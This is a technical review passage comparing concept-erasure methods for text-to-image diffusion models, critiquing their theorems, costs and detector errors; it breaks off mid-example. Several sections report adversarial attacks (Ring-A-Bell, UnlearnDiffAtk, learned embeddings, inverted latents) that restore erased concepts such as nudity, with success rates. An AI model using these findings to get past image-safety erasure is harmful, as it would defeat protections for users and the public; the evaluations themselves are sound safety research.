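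The adversarial tests also ran without the detector. Ring-A-Bell, an attack that doesn't need access to the target model, supplied 380 prompts designed to bring back erased objects. Four of them (1.05%) succeeded against Semantic Surgery, 15 (3.95%) against MACE and 16 (4.21%) against Receler. UnlearnDiffAtk, which uses the model's own gradients to search for a prompt, never succeeded against Semantic Surgery.

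Xiong and colleagues attribute this result to the text check. An attacker needs text that scores below the threshold but still makes the model draw the target, and they consider these requirements contradictory. But the text "a road" scored below the threshold and still produced trees, so some text can meet both. The attack may also have failed because it improves a prompt in small steps by following gradients, and a hard threshold provides little gradient to follow. A different kind of search might find text that works.

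Only one other group seems to have tested Semantic Surgery. *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (Saha, Anguluri and Gaur, 2026) compares 15 erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using paraphrases, prompts about neighbouring concepts and two adversarial attacks. In these tests, Semantic Surgery was vulnerable mostly to the adversarial attacks, one of which was UnlearnDiffAtk. This conflicts with the zero success rate that Xiong and colleagues report. The two groups may have adapted the attack differently or used different thresholds, which have to be set separately for each target. Saha and colleagues also present a competing method, PARSE. They describe feedback as part of Semantic Surgery but don't compare results with and without it, so their study can't show whether the feedback helps.

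Lu and colleagues gave models part of a picture to complete, a test that Xiong and colleagues did not run. Lu and colleagues also recommend testing with classifier guidance, in which a separate classifier's gradients push the image towards the concept during generation. Semantic Surgery leaves the denoiser unchanged, so it would probably do poorly on such tests without the loop, though the loop's detector might catch some of the results.

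There also seem to be no published tests of the loop on newer models. Xiong and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4 because most earlier work did, and they call testing on SDXL or Stable Diffusion 3 a crucial next step. The text check relies on concepts having clear directions in CLIP's embedding space. A model that also uses T5 would need new directions and thresholds, and the subtraction might work less well there.

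### The bound on the second pass

The paper also offers a theoretical argument that the second pass reduces latent concept persistence. Its Theorem 3 concerns the risk R(e), the probability that an image drawn from the embedding e contains a persistent target. Write e₀ for the prompt's original embedding and e₁ = e₀ − s\*D\* for the one used in the second pass, where s\* is the strength and D\* the joint direction. The theorem states that

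R(e₁) ≤ R(e₀) − s\* k ‖∇R(e₀)‖ ‖D\*‖ + (L/2) s\*² ‖D\*‖²

The gradient ∇R(e₀) points in the direction in which the risk rises fastest. k is a positive lower limit on the cosine between that direction and D\*, and L is an upper limit on how quickly the gradient can change between embeddings. The second term is the reduction in risk predicted from the slope at e₀, and the last term is the most that curvature can offset that reduction.

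The bound guarantees a reduction only if

s\* < 2k ‖∇R(e₀)‖ / (L ‖D\*‖)

The paper gives no estimates of k, L or the gradient. Suppose that the risk of trees for "a road" is 0.6, the gradient has length 0.8, D\* has length 1, k is 0.5 and L is 1. The limit on s\* is then 0.8. For the strength of 0.83 in the earlier road example, the bound is 0.6 − 0.33 + 0.34 = 0.61, which allows a small increase in risk. A strength of 0.4 would lower the bound to 0.52. If L were 0.2, the bound at 0.83 would be about 0.34. A smoothness bound is most informative for small steps, but the method usually subtracts most of D\*.

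The theorem also compares the second pass with the wrong starting point. It bounds the risk relative to the original embedding e₀, but the loop is meant to improve on the first pass, whose embedding is e₀ − sD if the text check found a target. The main text claims that the risk falls relative to the first pass and presents this as theoretically supported, but the appendix acknowledges that this version only "heuristically captures this intended consequence".

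The distinction doesn't matter for "a road", because the text check subtracted nothing, so the first pass used e₀ and the theorem applies directly. For "a road lined with oaks", both passes used the same embedding and so had the same risk, though that risk may have been lower than R(e₀).

A theorem about what the loop adds would start at the first-pass embedding and consider the additional step s\*D\* − sD. With one target, this step is (s\* − s)D, which is zero in the oaks example, so there would be no reduction to prove.

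Even when the starting point is right, the theorem assumes much of what it is meant to show. It assumes that k is positive, which means that subtracting a little of D\* lowers the risk, provided that the gradient isn't zero. Xiong and colleagues justify this assumption by noting that D\* includes the names of the targets that the detector found. But in latent concept persistence, the denoiser may be adding trees without any influence from the text, and the theorem doesn't establish that subtracting "tree" from the text counteracts this. The road pictures and the results on missed paraphrases suggest that it can.

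Researchers could easily test the assumption by generating a few hundred images of "a road" at each of several strengths from 0 to 1, using the same seeds at every strength, and counting the trees. The counts would show whether the risk falls at first and whether it rises again at high strengths.

### The guarantee for the text correction

Theorem 4 is meant to guarantee completeness for the text correction itself. Write P(e) for the probability that an image drawn from e contains the target, e′ for the corrected embedding and e° for the embedding of the same prompt without the target. The proof has three steps:

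1. The distance between e′ and e° is at most x + δ‖D‖, where x is the error of removing a concept by subtraction and δ is the error in the text score.
2. If P changes by at most M for each unit of distance, then P(e′) differs from P(e°) by at most M(x + δ‖D‖).
3. The embedding e° doesn't contain the target, so P(e°) = 0, and P(e′) is at most M(x + δ‖D‖).

The third step fails in exactly the cases that the loop exists to handle. For the invented road, the prompt doesn't mention trees and the method subtracts nothing, so e′ and e° are the same and both errors are zero. The theorem then implies that the model never draws a tree, although 60% of its pictures contain one. Without the third step, the result is

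P(e′) ≤ P(e°) + M(x + δ‖D‖)

The term P(e°) is the probability that the model generates the target from a prompt that doesn't mention it. It has the same role as R₀ in the bound for TEA, and better text editing can't remove it. After the proof, Xiong and colleagues add that the loop reduces any remaining risk empirically, so they rely on their experiments for this term.

The support for the first step is also weaker than it looks. They cite their low failure rates on objects as evidence that x is small, so the theorem partly restates the results it is supposed to explain. The proof also treats prompts with inaccurate text scores as rare exceptions, but uncertain scores are common for paraphrases. Raising the text threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 increased the failures on paraphrases from 6.4% to 24.2%, so at least 18% of the paraphrased images must have come from prompts with scores between those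 two values. The cosines of these prompts were therefore less than 0.06 above the threshold b.

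## Checking and steering the image while it forms

Semantic Surgery runs its detector only on finished pictures, so each correction takes a second full run of the denoiser. Other methods detect the target while the picture is still forming and correct the picture from that point on. They can use an estimate of the finished picture, the denoiser's attention maps, or its noise predictions.

### Estimating the finished picture

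A half-formed latent image looks like static for much of the process, but each noise prediction implies a guess at the final picture. At step t, the latent image is a mixture

x_t = √A_t x₀ + √(1 − A_t) n

where x₀ is the clean image, n is noise and A_t is the share of signal left. Replacing n with the predicted noise e and solving for x₀ gives the clean-image estimate

x₀ ≈ (x_t − √(1 − A_t) e) / √A_t

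The decoder can turn this estimate into pixels for an ordinary detector.

Early estimates are blurred because the denoiser was trained to minimise squared error, so its best prediction is an average over all the pictures x_t could still become. If a road could still end up with either trees or open fields beside it, the estimate shows something in between. Dividing by √A_t also multiplies any error in e by √((1 − A_t)/A_t). In Stable Diffusion's schedule of 1,000 noise levels, A_t is about 0.04 at level 800 and 0.43 at level 400, so the error grows about fivefold at level 800 but hardly at all at level 400. Waiting gives the detector a clearer picture but leaves less room for correction, because the later steps mostly add detail to a layout that has already settled.

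Meng, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Corrector*, handle this by checking twice, at 80% and 40% of the maximum noise level. In their examples from Stable Diffusion 2.1, bodies and birds are visible in early estimates, while Van Gogh's style becomes recognisable only later. If the detector finds the target, the method changes the output of the cross-attention layers for the remaining steps to

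(1 − M) × attention to the prompt + M × attention to a replacement text

The user chooses the replacement text in advance. After the first check, the mask M covers only the parts of the image that match the target's name more strongly than average. The prompt doesn't have to contain that name, because the method encodes it separately. After the second check, M equals one everywhere, because a style can fill the whole picture and few steps remain to change it. From then on, the prompt has almost no direct influence, and the picture's content comes mainly from what has already formed.

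Meng and colleagues use replacement because they found that editing the prompt or using negative guidance couldn't remove features that had already formed. They tested six concepts, covering unsafe content, objects and painting styles, and report that after correction most of the concepts appeared in fewer than 5% of images.

A classifier can also steer the denoiser directly. In classifier guidance, the classifier estimates P(s|x_t), the probability that the noisy image shows the target s, and the sampler adds

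u √(1 − A_t) ∇ log P(s|x_t)

to the noise prediction, where u sets the strength. This moves the image away from the target. The classifier has to work on noisy images. Otherwise, it has to judge the clean-image estimate, and the gradient must pass back through the denoiser, which takes more time and memory. *CGCE* (2025) argues for using a classifier because prompts that only imply a harmful concept can get past training-free steering.

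### Finding the target in attention maps

Attention maps can locate a target without decoding the image. The queries from the half-formed image are already available, so a method can compare them with keys for the target's name, whether or not the prompt contains it. But the raw maps are imprecise. When *Detect-and-Guide* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used the phrase "nude person", the map spread into the background and also highlighted a cat.

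They corrected this by optimising the phrase's embedding on eight generated images, five with nudity and three without. A segmentation model marked the exposed skin in the five, and training adjusted the embedding until its attention map matched those marks. The correct map for the three safe images is empty, so training on them reduced the embedding's attention to things like cats. The denoiser's weights stayed the same.

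During generation, Detect-and-Guide (DAG) computes this map at each step and uses it to control negative guidance of the kind in Safe Latent Diffusion. The factor μ, which sets how strongly the guidance pushes away from the unwanted text, is zero wherever the map is below 0.01. Elsewhere, subject to a further filter from an earlier method, it is

μ = 5am

where a is the share of the map with values of at least 0.5, and m rises from 1 to 5 with the map's value at that point. If no part of the map reaches 0.5, a is zero and the method changes nothing. A figure that fills a fifth of the picture gets a μ of up to 5, but one that fills a fiftieth gets at most 0.5, so small figures in the background receive a much weaker correction.

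Li and colleagues generated four images for each of 931 sexual prompts from I2P and used NudeNet to count exposed body parts of five kinds. The count was 1,070 for the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4, 207 for the strongest version of Safe Latent Diffusion, and 86 for DAG. Two fine-tuned models had lower counts, 63 for ESD-u and 56 for MACE, but their images matched ordinary captions less well. On a caption-matching score based on a vision-language model, DAG reached 0.72, the unedited model 0.70, ESD-u 0.63 and MACE 0.59. DAG does not use NudeNet to make its corrections, so this count is a more independent test than the one for Semantic Surgery's loop.

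The correction may still affect harmless pictures. For 1,000 ordinary captions, the FID between DAG's images and the original model's was 23.67. It would be zero if DAG had left every picture unchanged. Either the maps triggered corrections in many pictures without nudity, or the two sets of images were generated with slightly different settings. ESD-u changed the pictures more, with an FID of 50.55. SDID, which uses a direction for unsafe content found in the U-Net's middle layer, changed them less, with an FID of 1.52.

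DAG can fail when a prompt triggers an unsafe image that the model has memorised. Li and colleagues found that these images take shape within the first five steps. DAG's guidance starts only after those steps, when the image is already hard to change, so it has little effect. Starting earlier would mean relying on maps from an image that is almost entirely noise.

Sparse autoencoder features could also serve as detectors. However, Shi and colleagues note earlier findings that steering generation with these features can produce abnormal activations and visual artefacts.

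### IRECE and inputs other than text

*M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested erased models with learned embeddings and inverted latents besides text. A learned embedding is a vector that a personalisation tool fits to reference pictures. An inverted latent is starting noise that image editors compute from an existing picture before changing it. The benchmark's main measure, the concept reproduction rate, is the percentage of generated images in which GroundingDINO detects the erased concept.

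The ten CIFAR-10 classes were erased from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with three methods. The table gives average rates. Each non-text input came from either the erased model or the original one. The inverted latents in the table were combined with an empty prompt.

| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial prompts | 66.7% | 36.9% | 14.8% |
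| Learned embedding, original model | 41.2% | 35.7% | 12.4% |
| Learned embedding, erased model | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Inverted latent, original model | 57.3% | 95.2% | 79.0% |
| Inverted latent, erased model | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Receler's adversarial training protected it against hostile text but not against inverted latents. With an empty prompt, the two predictions in the guidance formula are identical, so guidance has no effect, and an erasure that works through the target's name is never triggered. But the high rates don't prove that the models kept their knowledge of the concepts, because the starting noise already encodes a particular picture, and inversion can roughly reconstruct even pictures that a model never saw in training.

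Weng and colleagues propose IRECE (Inference-time Robustness Enhancement for Concept Erasure) to protect such models without retraining them. It intervenes once:

1. Denoise as usual with the erased model until noise level 781, which comes after 10 of the 50 steps.
2. Compute cross-attention maps for the target's name in every layer, enlarge them to a common size and add them up.
3. Set a mask M to one where the combined map is at least 0.4, and to zero elsewhere.
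4. Replace the masked part of the latent image with fresh noise n, so that x becomes (1 − M)x + Mn.
5. Finish the image with the erased model.

The paper describes taking the maps from the original model, but its algorithm takes them from the erased model when that model produced the latent. The choice could matter, because a model whose response to "airplane" has changed may locate airplanes less accurately.

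In the hardest setting, with latents from the erased model and an empty prompt, IRECE lowered the rate from 92.9% to 35.1% for ESD, from 94.4% to 42.2% for Receler and from 94.9% to 54.4% for UCE. The smallest of these drops is roughly 40 percentage points, although the abstract describes the reduction as "up to 40%". All three reduced rates are still well above those for ordinary prompts.

Results varied widely around these averages from class to class. Weng and colleagues report in their supplement that, with ESD, the rate for trucks fell from 90.7% to 9.3%, while the rate for automobiles fell only from 98.0% to 62.7%. With UCE, automobiles still appeared in 82.0% of images. In most settings, the gains were also smaller when the prompt named the target. With such prompts, the rate for ESD with latents from the erased model fell from about 57% to 44%.

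IRECE has the model redraw the region from new noise, but nothing in that noise steers it away from the target. The surroundings can therefore bring the target back, as they did when Lu and colleagues used erased models to fill a hole in a picture. This could explain why automobiles were so persistent, if the mask left a street or a parking space around them. A road with trees might have the same problem, since the erased model would redraw the roadside with whatever it usually associates with one.

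Timing also matters for IRECE. Weng and colleagues found that intervening too early disrupts the image's overall structure, while intervening too late causes visible seams and leaves parts of the target. They attribute the problems with late intervention to the small number of remaining steps. The noise level may also contribute. At level 781, noise makes up about 96% of the latent image by variance, so a patch of pure noise closely matches its surroundings. At level 481, the share is only about 70%, and the patch is much noisier than the inputs the denoiser was trained on at that level.

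The published tests of IRECE cover only inverted latents made from pictures that contain the target, and they show image quality only through examples. IRECE does not separately check whether the target is present. If the target is "tree" and a hedge matches it strongly enough to pass the threshold, the method redraws the hedge. Its false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts still needs to be measured.

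### Using the denoiser as a classifier

A diffusion model can classify images without a separate detector. Known noise is added to a picture, and the denoiser predicts that noise once with each of several candidate texts. The text that gives the smallest error fits the picture best. If the error is smaller with "tree" than with "field", the denoiser has in effect classified the picture as one of a tree.

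*Concept Removal Guidance* (2026) derives a related score for use during generation. It defines the target's presence as the expected log-likelihood of the target in images drawn from the prompt, which it rewrites as a difference between two divergences. Leaving out constants and the weights for each step, one can estimate this as the average of

‖e(x, c) − e(x, ∅)‖² − ‖e(x, c) − e(x, s)‖²

where c is the prompt and s the target's name. The score is high when the prediction with the prompt is closer to the prediction with the target's name than to the one with empty text. *Inference Time Concept Removal Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* describes the correction that follows. At each step, it makes the smallest change to the prediction that keeps the score below a chosen limit. Pictures with little sign of the target should therefore change little.

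This score may be a weak signal for trees that the prompt didn't request. Once trees have formed beside the road, the denoiser will keep refining them with or without the word "tree", so all three predictions may become similar and the score may approach zero. An external detector wouldn't have this problem, because it uses the picture rather than the differences between predictions.

*SDErasure* (Miao, Fang and colleagues) uses a diffusion classifier during training to find the steps that matter most for a concept. The researchers observe that each concept depends on a narrow set of steps, which differs between concepts. Training then shifts the model's predictions at the selected steps either towards those for another concept or simply away from those for the target. Two further loss terms preserve the early steps and other concepts. Miao and colleagues report that this reduced FID from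 9.51 to 6.74, presumably compared with an earlier method.

SDErasure uses its classifier only during training, so it can't react to a tree that appears in a particular picture. The model can also still draw what was erased. When Shi and colleagues added selected features to an SDErasure model, a detector found the erased bicycles in 81% of images. When they added random features instead, it found them in 44%, so even an untargeted disturbance undid part of this erasure.

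Other researchers have used timing to limit side effects. *Concept Unlearning by Modeling Key Steps of Diffusion Process* (2025) fine-tunes only selected steps, and *TRCE* (2025) steers early, while outlines are still forming. *Not All Steps Matter* (2026) suppresses a concept without training, and varies from step to step how strongly it suppresses and which internal directions it targets. It reports stronger removal than constant suppression, with most of the lost image quality restored. The best time to act probably depends on the concept, since a body shows up in the layout and a painter's brushwork mostly in the detail.

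### Compared with checking the finished image

The table compares four methods for an image that takes 50 steps. An image normally needs 100 noise predictions, two per step. The totals exclude the computation for detectors and decoding.

| Method | When it checks | Noise predictions | What it can redraw | Check after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic Surgery | After the last step | 100, or 200 with a second pass | Whole picture | None |
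| Concept Corrector | At two points on the way | About 100 | A region, or everything after the late check | Only if the early check led to the correction |
| DAG | At each step after the fifth | Up to 145 | Detected region | At the next step |
| IRECE | Locates the target once | About 101 | Masked region | None |

Correcting images during generation doesn't always take less computation than correcting them afterward. DAG's total is based on an extra noise prediction at every step from the sixth on, while Semantic Surgery runs a second pass only when its detector finds a target concept. By this count, the two methods use the same amount of computation when 45% of images need a second pass, and Semantic Surgery uses less when fewer do. Concept Corrector avoids both the extra predictions and the second pass, but it has to decode and examine two estimates for every image.

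Methods that correct a region of the image as it forms should preserve layout better than generating the image a second time. They keep what has already formed, such as a road, the horizon and the light, while a second pass starts from noise and may rearrange these, even with the same seed. This advantage depends on an accurate mask and is smaller for styles, which have no clear boundary.

A finished picture can show the detector details that an early estimate may lack, such as small objects, lettering and brushwork. Concept Corrector doesn't examine anything that emerges after its second check. DAG can respond until the end of generation, but only to what its attention map captures. A detector trained on ordinary photographs may also misread a blurred estimate, so its error rates on finished pictures don't apply to estimates.

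None of the four methods checks its final image after making a correction. Adding a detector at the end of DAG or Concept Corrector would take one more detector run per image, and the system could then run a second pass only on images where the earlier correction failed.

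## Using generated images to train the erasure

Methods that correct pictures during or after generation have to repeat their work for every image. Other methods use images to change the model's weights once. Most of these train on a set of images prepared in advance. Only a few run a loop that tests the edited model, finds what still brings the concept back, and repeats the erasure on that. The difference matters because images prepared before the edit can't include the failures that remain after it.

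### Erasing, searching and erasing again

*Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents RECE, an early feedback loop that uses text vectors instead of images. RECE first erases the concept with UCE's formula. It then searches for a text vector that makes the edited key and value matrices produce nearly the same outputs as the original matrices did for the concept's name. Such a vector usually exists because UCE changes which text leads to which output but leaves almost all outputs reachable. RECE maps this vector to the harmless substitute as well, then searches again.

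Each step has an exact solution, so the whole procedure takes 3.4 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for UCE alone. A penalty keeps the new vectors short, because erasing a shorter vector changes the weights less. Without the penalty, the model drew unrelated things poorly.

Gong and colleagues used three rounds for inappropriate content and one for styles. To choose the number for nudity, they ran five rounds and generated a picture from each round's vector. Only the first three pictures showed nudity, so erasing the last two vectors would have damaged the model for no benefit. The researchers used the pictures to decide when to stop, but not to make the edits.

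On the I2P prompts, NudeNet found 66 exposed body parts with RECE, 186 with UCE and 646 with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4. RECE changed ordinary pictures only slightly more than UCE did. But the UnlearnDiffAtk attack still succeeded against RECE on 65% of 143 prompts, compared with 80% against UCE.

The search is also limited by the word it starts from. When Gong and colleagues generated 60 pictures from the prompt "nudity", they counted 89 female body parts and one male. RECE reduced detections of female nudity on I2P from 204 to 8, but detections of male nudity only from 56 to 10.

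Newer closed-form methods build on this approach. ErasePro extends the edit to the text encoder. SPEED, which *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) describes as a further step, restricts the edit to directions that interfere least with other concepts. Lu and colleagues found that a model edited with RECE could still finish a half-formed picture of the erased concept, and neither change addresses this weakness.

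### Adding pictures of the concept

*One Image is Worth a Thousand Words* (2025) erased nudity using lists of four, seven and ten words for the concept. Longer lists removed more nudity, but the improvement levelled off and image quality fell. The paper's method, Co-Erasing, therefore adds reference images of the concept during training. One cross-attention branch processes the text and another the image, and the layer adds their outputs. Training pushes the model away from this combination.

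These images can make the erasure too broad. A picture of a gun also shows a certain shape, a grip and a background, and training may suppress those as well. In *Beyond Text Prompts*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested this by erasing guns and then asking for objects with a similar shape or context. The table gives the percentage of images that still showed the requested object, and how often UnlearnDiffAtk brought back guns.

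| Method | Successful attacks | Phone | Camera | Umbrella |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | – | 98.0% | 92.5% | 96.3% |
| ESD | 20% | 79.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% |
| UCE | 36% | 93.9% | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| Co-Erasing | 10% | 53.1% | 39.7% | 55.6% |
| TICoE | 2% | 95.9% | 92.1% | 96.3% |

Co-Erasing halved the success rate of attacks on ESD, but it also cut the share of camera prompts that produced a camera from 92% to 40%. The percentages suggest only about 50 to 65 images per object, but that drop is far too large to be chance. Similarly, after Co-Erasing removed the tench, a freshwater fish, only 48% of goldfish prompts still produced goldfish.

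TICoE is Li and colleagues' own method, and it changes both the text and the images. For the text, GPT-5 writes varied descriptions of the target, such as "gothic church" and "church tower". At each training step, the method takes a random weighted average of their embeddings,

m = Σ wᵢcᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σ wᵢ = 1

so m always lies between real descriptions and training covers the space between them.

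Before training, TICoE has the unedited model generate one set of 200 images of the target concept. Each training step picks one image, adds noise to it and combines its features at three sizes, using a small transformer trained along with the denoiser. The training target is ESD's reversed guidance, with m in place of the embedding of the concept's name. ESD also trains on the model's own images, but TICoE gives the denoiser noised versions of finished images and varies the text.

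The loss contains no term for preserving cameras or anything else. Li and colleagues attribute the better preservation to the three image sizes, which should help the model distinguish a gun from things that look like one. Their tests don't establish this, because when they removed the multi-size features, they reported that the attack rate rose from 2% to 16% but not how many cameras were preserved.

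The camera score is also sensitive to the settings. It fell from 92% to 75% with 100 reference images instead of 200, and to 71% when the image features had half the weight. If the researchers chose their settings using this test, the published score is probably somewhat too high. The attack rate was 12% to 22% with 20, 40 or 50 descriptions, compared with 2% in the final version. TICoE's advantage over Co-Erasing on cameras is large enough to hold despite these doubts, but its lead in attack resistance is less certain.

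### Pairing images to avoid with images to keep

Bi-Erasing, from Chen, Wang and Li (2025), in *Bi-Erasing*, gives the model something to draw in place of the target. Each training step uses one image to avoid and one safe image to move towards. A mask replaces most of the background with the picture's average colour, so that the model doesn't learn to avoid bedrooms along with nudity. A CLIP image encoder then turns the two pictures into vectors n and p for the denoiser's cross-attention. The frozen original model supplies two targets:

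new e(x, n) ← e(x, ∅) − η [e(x, n) − e(x, ∅)]

new e(x, p) ← e(x, p) + ω [e(x, p) − e(x, ∅)]

The first target is the same as ESD's, except that an image replaces the concept's name. The second target makes the model respond more strongly to the safe image than it originally did. The loss is a weighted sum of the squared errors for both targets. Training starts by pushing the model away from the concept and gradually increases the pull towards safe content.

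Chen and colleagues tested what each part of the training contributes by generating 500 images from five short prompts, such as "naked person". The unedited model produced nudity 91% of the time. Training with text alone lowered this to 48%, adding image pairs lowered it to 32%, and also masking the backgrounds lowered it to 18%. With image pairs but no text, the rate was still 90%. Users normally supply only text, and training on image pairs alone barely changes how the model responds to text.

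On the I2P prompts, NudeNet made 80 detections with Bi-Erasing, 104 with Co-Erasing, 130 with ESD and 507 with the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.5. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 63% of the time against Bi-Erasing, 71% against Co-Erasing and 76% against ESD. Image quality was similar for all three. Bi-Erasing's gains are moderate, and it needs suitable safe images, which Chen and colleagues say are still difficult to choose.

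Positive guidance towards safe content can also weaken the erasure. In a preliminary experiment, suppression alone left nudity in 48% of images, while adding positive guidance left it in 57% but slightly improved FID. Stronger suppression also damages images, so the two need to be balanced.

### Copying a correction into the weights

*Concept Acupuncturist* uses the model's internal activity as training data. Like SAeUron, it works on sparse-autoencoder features, but SAeUron has to suppress them during every generation. Concept Acupuncturist makes a similar correction once and trains the model to reproduce it:

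1. Run the model on 50 prompts with the target and on others without it. For each feature in four cross-attention blocks, calculate how much larger its share of the block's activity is when the prompt contains the target.
2. Choose the block with the highest-scoring feature, and keep every feature in it that scores at least a fifth as high.
3. Multiply these features by a negative number, such as −8 for the strongest nudity feature, and by proportionally smaller ones for the weaker features. Decode the result into a corrected output for the block.
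4. Train only that block to produce the corrected output from its original input.

If B is the block being trained, h its input and y the desired output, the loss is

average ‖B(h) − y‖² with the target + λ × average ‖B(h) − y‖² without the target

In the second term, y is the block's original output, so this term preserves other content. Training uses stored inputs and outputs instead of generating images, which cut the training time from 21 minutes to 11. But it also means the method doesn't check whether the edited model still generates the target.

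The main experiments used SDXL-Turbo, a fast model that needs only one to four denoising steps. The table gives the percentage of images generated with four steps in which a classifier no longer found the target concept.

| Target | Unedited model | Best earlier method tested | Concept Acupuncturist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 11.6% | 71.2% | 97.6% |
| Van Gogh's style | 7.7% | 66.1% | 62.5% |
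| Church | 0.8% | 21.6% | 70.4% |
| Parachute | 2.0% | 82.8% | 46.0% |

The method clearly does best on nudity and churches, but more than half of the parachute images still showed a parachute. Scraps of fabric sometimes remained even when the shape was gone. Xiahou and colleagues suggest that the features for parachutes are more scattered, since the method found nine of them and only two for nudity. ESD had the best earlier result on parachutes, but its 82.8% partly reflects damage, because its images had become abstract and cartoonish. On the slower SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.4, Concept Acupuncturist removed the parachute from at least 98% of images.

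Xiahou and colleagues emphasise an average lead of 36 percentage points, which comes from one-step generation. In that setting, the classifier failed to find Van Gogh's style in 58% of the unedited model's images, so one-step generation is a poor test of whether the style has been erased.

The method also doesn't specify what should replace the concept it suppresses. When erasing nudity, it sometimes removed the whole person, whereas UCE and ESD can steer the model towards a specific replacement, such as a clothed figure.

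### Rewarding images without the concept

Reinforcement learning allows a true feedback loop using generated images. The current model generates images, a scoring program rates them, and training makes the higher-rated ones more likely. The method needs no example of the correct image, which *ForceForget* (2026) gives as a reason for using it. *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion* (2026) also applies reinforcement learning to erasure, but *FlowErase-RL* (2026) documents the approach most fully.

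FlowErase-RL works on FLUX.1-schnell, a flow-matching model, which predicts a direction from noise to image instead of predicting the noise. For each prompt with the target, it generates a group of images and gives each a reward r. It then calculates

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

and adjusts the weights to make images with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. A limit on each update keeps the model from changing too abruptly. The next group comes from the updated model, so new failures can affect the training.

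For nudity, the reward is

r = αN − βS + γ CLIP(x, safe prompt)

Here N and S are a detector's scores for "neutral" and "sensitive", and the last term measures how well the image x fits the same prompt without nudity. The last term matters because a blank image would also score well on the detector. For objects and styles, the reward is the CLIP term alone, so no detector checks for the target. If the erased object is a church, for example, an image of a street with a small church could fit the prompt "a street" well and earn a high reward.

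A second reward protects other content. For an unrelated prompt c with a stored reference picture x_r, it is

r = CLIP(x, c) − λ [1 − cos(x, x_r)]

where cos compares the two pictures in CLIP's embedding space. The program chooses between the two rewards at random for each batch. If recent erasure rewards are high, it uses the protective reward more often, and if they fall too low, it returns to erasure.

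Under attacks on the nudity erasure, FlowErase-RL produced nudity 8.8% of the time, compared with 33.4% for DVE, which corrects generation without training, and 69.6% for a version of ESD for the same model. In the object tests, FlowErase-RL drew erased objects 0.8% of the time and other objects 98.1% of the time. ESD drew erased objects 54.8% of the time and other objects 55.4%, nearly the same rate, so it was a weak baseline.

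The CLIP score on ordinary captions rose from 31.33 to 32.57 after nudity was erased. The researchers take this as a sign that the model improved overall, but they had trained it to raise CLIP scores, so the gain should be checked with a different measure. The nudity results are more independent of the training reward, which came from a detector that rates whole images, while the I2P evaluation counts exposed body parts.

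Rare failures are harder for this kind of loop to correct. If the target appears in 1% of generated images and each group contains eight images, only about 8% of groups will include the target. In the other groups, the detector provides no signal for removing it, although the model still trains on differences in the other scores.

*EraseFlow* (2025) uses a reward without a detector, arguing that reliable detectors don't exist for arbitrary visual concepts. It gives a fixed reward to every generation path that starts from a safe prompt, such as "fully-dressed person", and zero to all others. This avoids detector errors, but the reward depends only on the prompt, regardless of what appears in the image.

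### One permanent correction or one for every image

A permanent correction takes more computing time at the start but adds little or none afterwards. On SDXL-Turbo, Xiahou and colleagues found that SAFREE added 14% to generation time, SAeUron 73%, and another steering method, TraSCE, 126%. At $4 per GPU-hour, they estimated the extra cost at $110 to $960 per million images. Concept Acupuncturist took about 11 minutes to prepare and train. SAeUron adds that much time over roughly 1,400 images, and SAFREE over about 7,000. TICoE took 52 minutes and Co-Erasing 121 on different hardware, so they need more images to make up for their training time.

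Per-image correction is better suited to a list of targets that changes often, because adding a target to Semantic Surgery requires only its name, a threshold and a detector that can recognise it. Permanent edits can also interfere with each other. When Xiahou and colleagues erased churches and then parachutes from the same block, the share of church prompts that no longer produced a church fell from 80% to 64%.

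Users can switch off a check that runs during generation more easily than they can reverse a change to the weights. But the permanence of a weight change also makes mistakes more serious for the provider. If an erasure damages the model's ability to generate cameras, every user gets worse cameras until the provider restores the old weights or trains again. If the check wrongly corrects an image, the mistake affects only that image, and the provider can adjust the check's threshold the same day.

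Correcting each image has the clearest advantage when a prompt doesn't mention the target. RECE, Co-Erasing, TICoE, Bi-Erasing, Concept Acupuncturist and FlowErase-RL all aim their erasure at prompts, vectors or pictures that represent the concept, and none specifically trains on a prompt like "a road" that happens to produce trees. The training terms that protect other content may even preserve the association between roads and trees. If "a road" were among FlowErase-RL's unrelated prompts and its reference picture had trees, the model would earn a higher reward for keeping them. Concept Acupuncturist would likewise train its block to reproduce the original output for that prompt.

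A detector on finished images would flag any of those trees it recognised, whatever the prompt. It could also supply the missing training data. A provider could save the prompts that led to flagged images, remove those prompts from the protected set, and use them in the next round of reward-based training. The training would then cover associations that nobody had thought to list, though it would still leave out trees that the detector missed.

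## How feedback can damage images or let the concept return

When the detector in a feedback loop finds an erased concept that isn't there, the loop changes an image that needed no correction. When Xiong and colleagues erased automobiles with Semantic Surgery, the detector sometimes mistook a truck for an automobile. The loop then subtracted "automobile" from the truck prompt and generated the image again.

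### What detector errors cost

Semantic Surgery did more damage to images of other classes when it erased automobiles than when it erased any of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes. The unedited model drew the right object in 87.6% of images of those nine classes, but this fell to 79.8% after Semantic Surgery erased automobiles. Among the six other methods tested, the lowest figure after erasing automobiles was MACE's 83.1%. Erasing airplanes, cats or ships with Semantic Surgery did not reduce accuracy on the remaining classes.

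The percentages imply 450 images, so about 35 lost their object. Only 50 of the prompts were for trucks, and the unedited model drew a recognisable truck for 44 of them. If misread trucks explained the whole loss, the loop would have ruined about 35 of those 44. Xiong and colleagues describe the misreading as occasional, so something else probably contributed. The text check may also have scored some truck prompts as containing "automobile". The paper gives results without the loop only as averages over all ten classes, which isn't enough to separate the two causes.

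Such errors add up when the target is rare. Suppose a service generates 10,000 images, and 100 of them (1%) contain the target. The detector finds the target in 95% of those 100 images and wrongly reports it in 3% of the other 9,900.

- It finds 95 of the 100 images with the target and misses 5.
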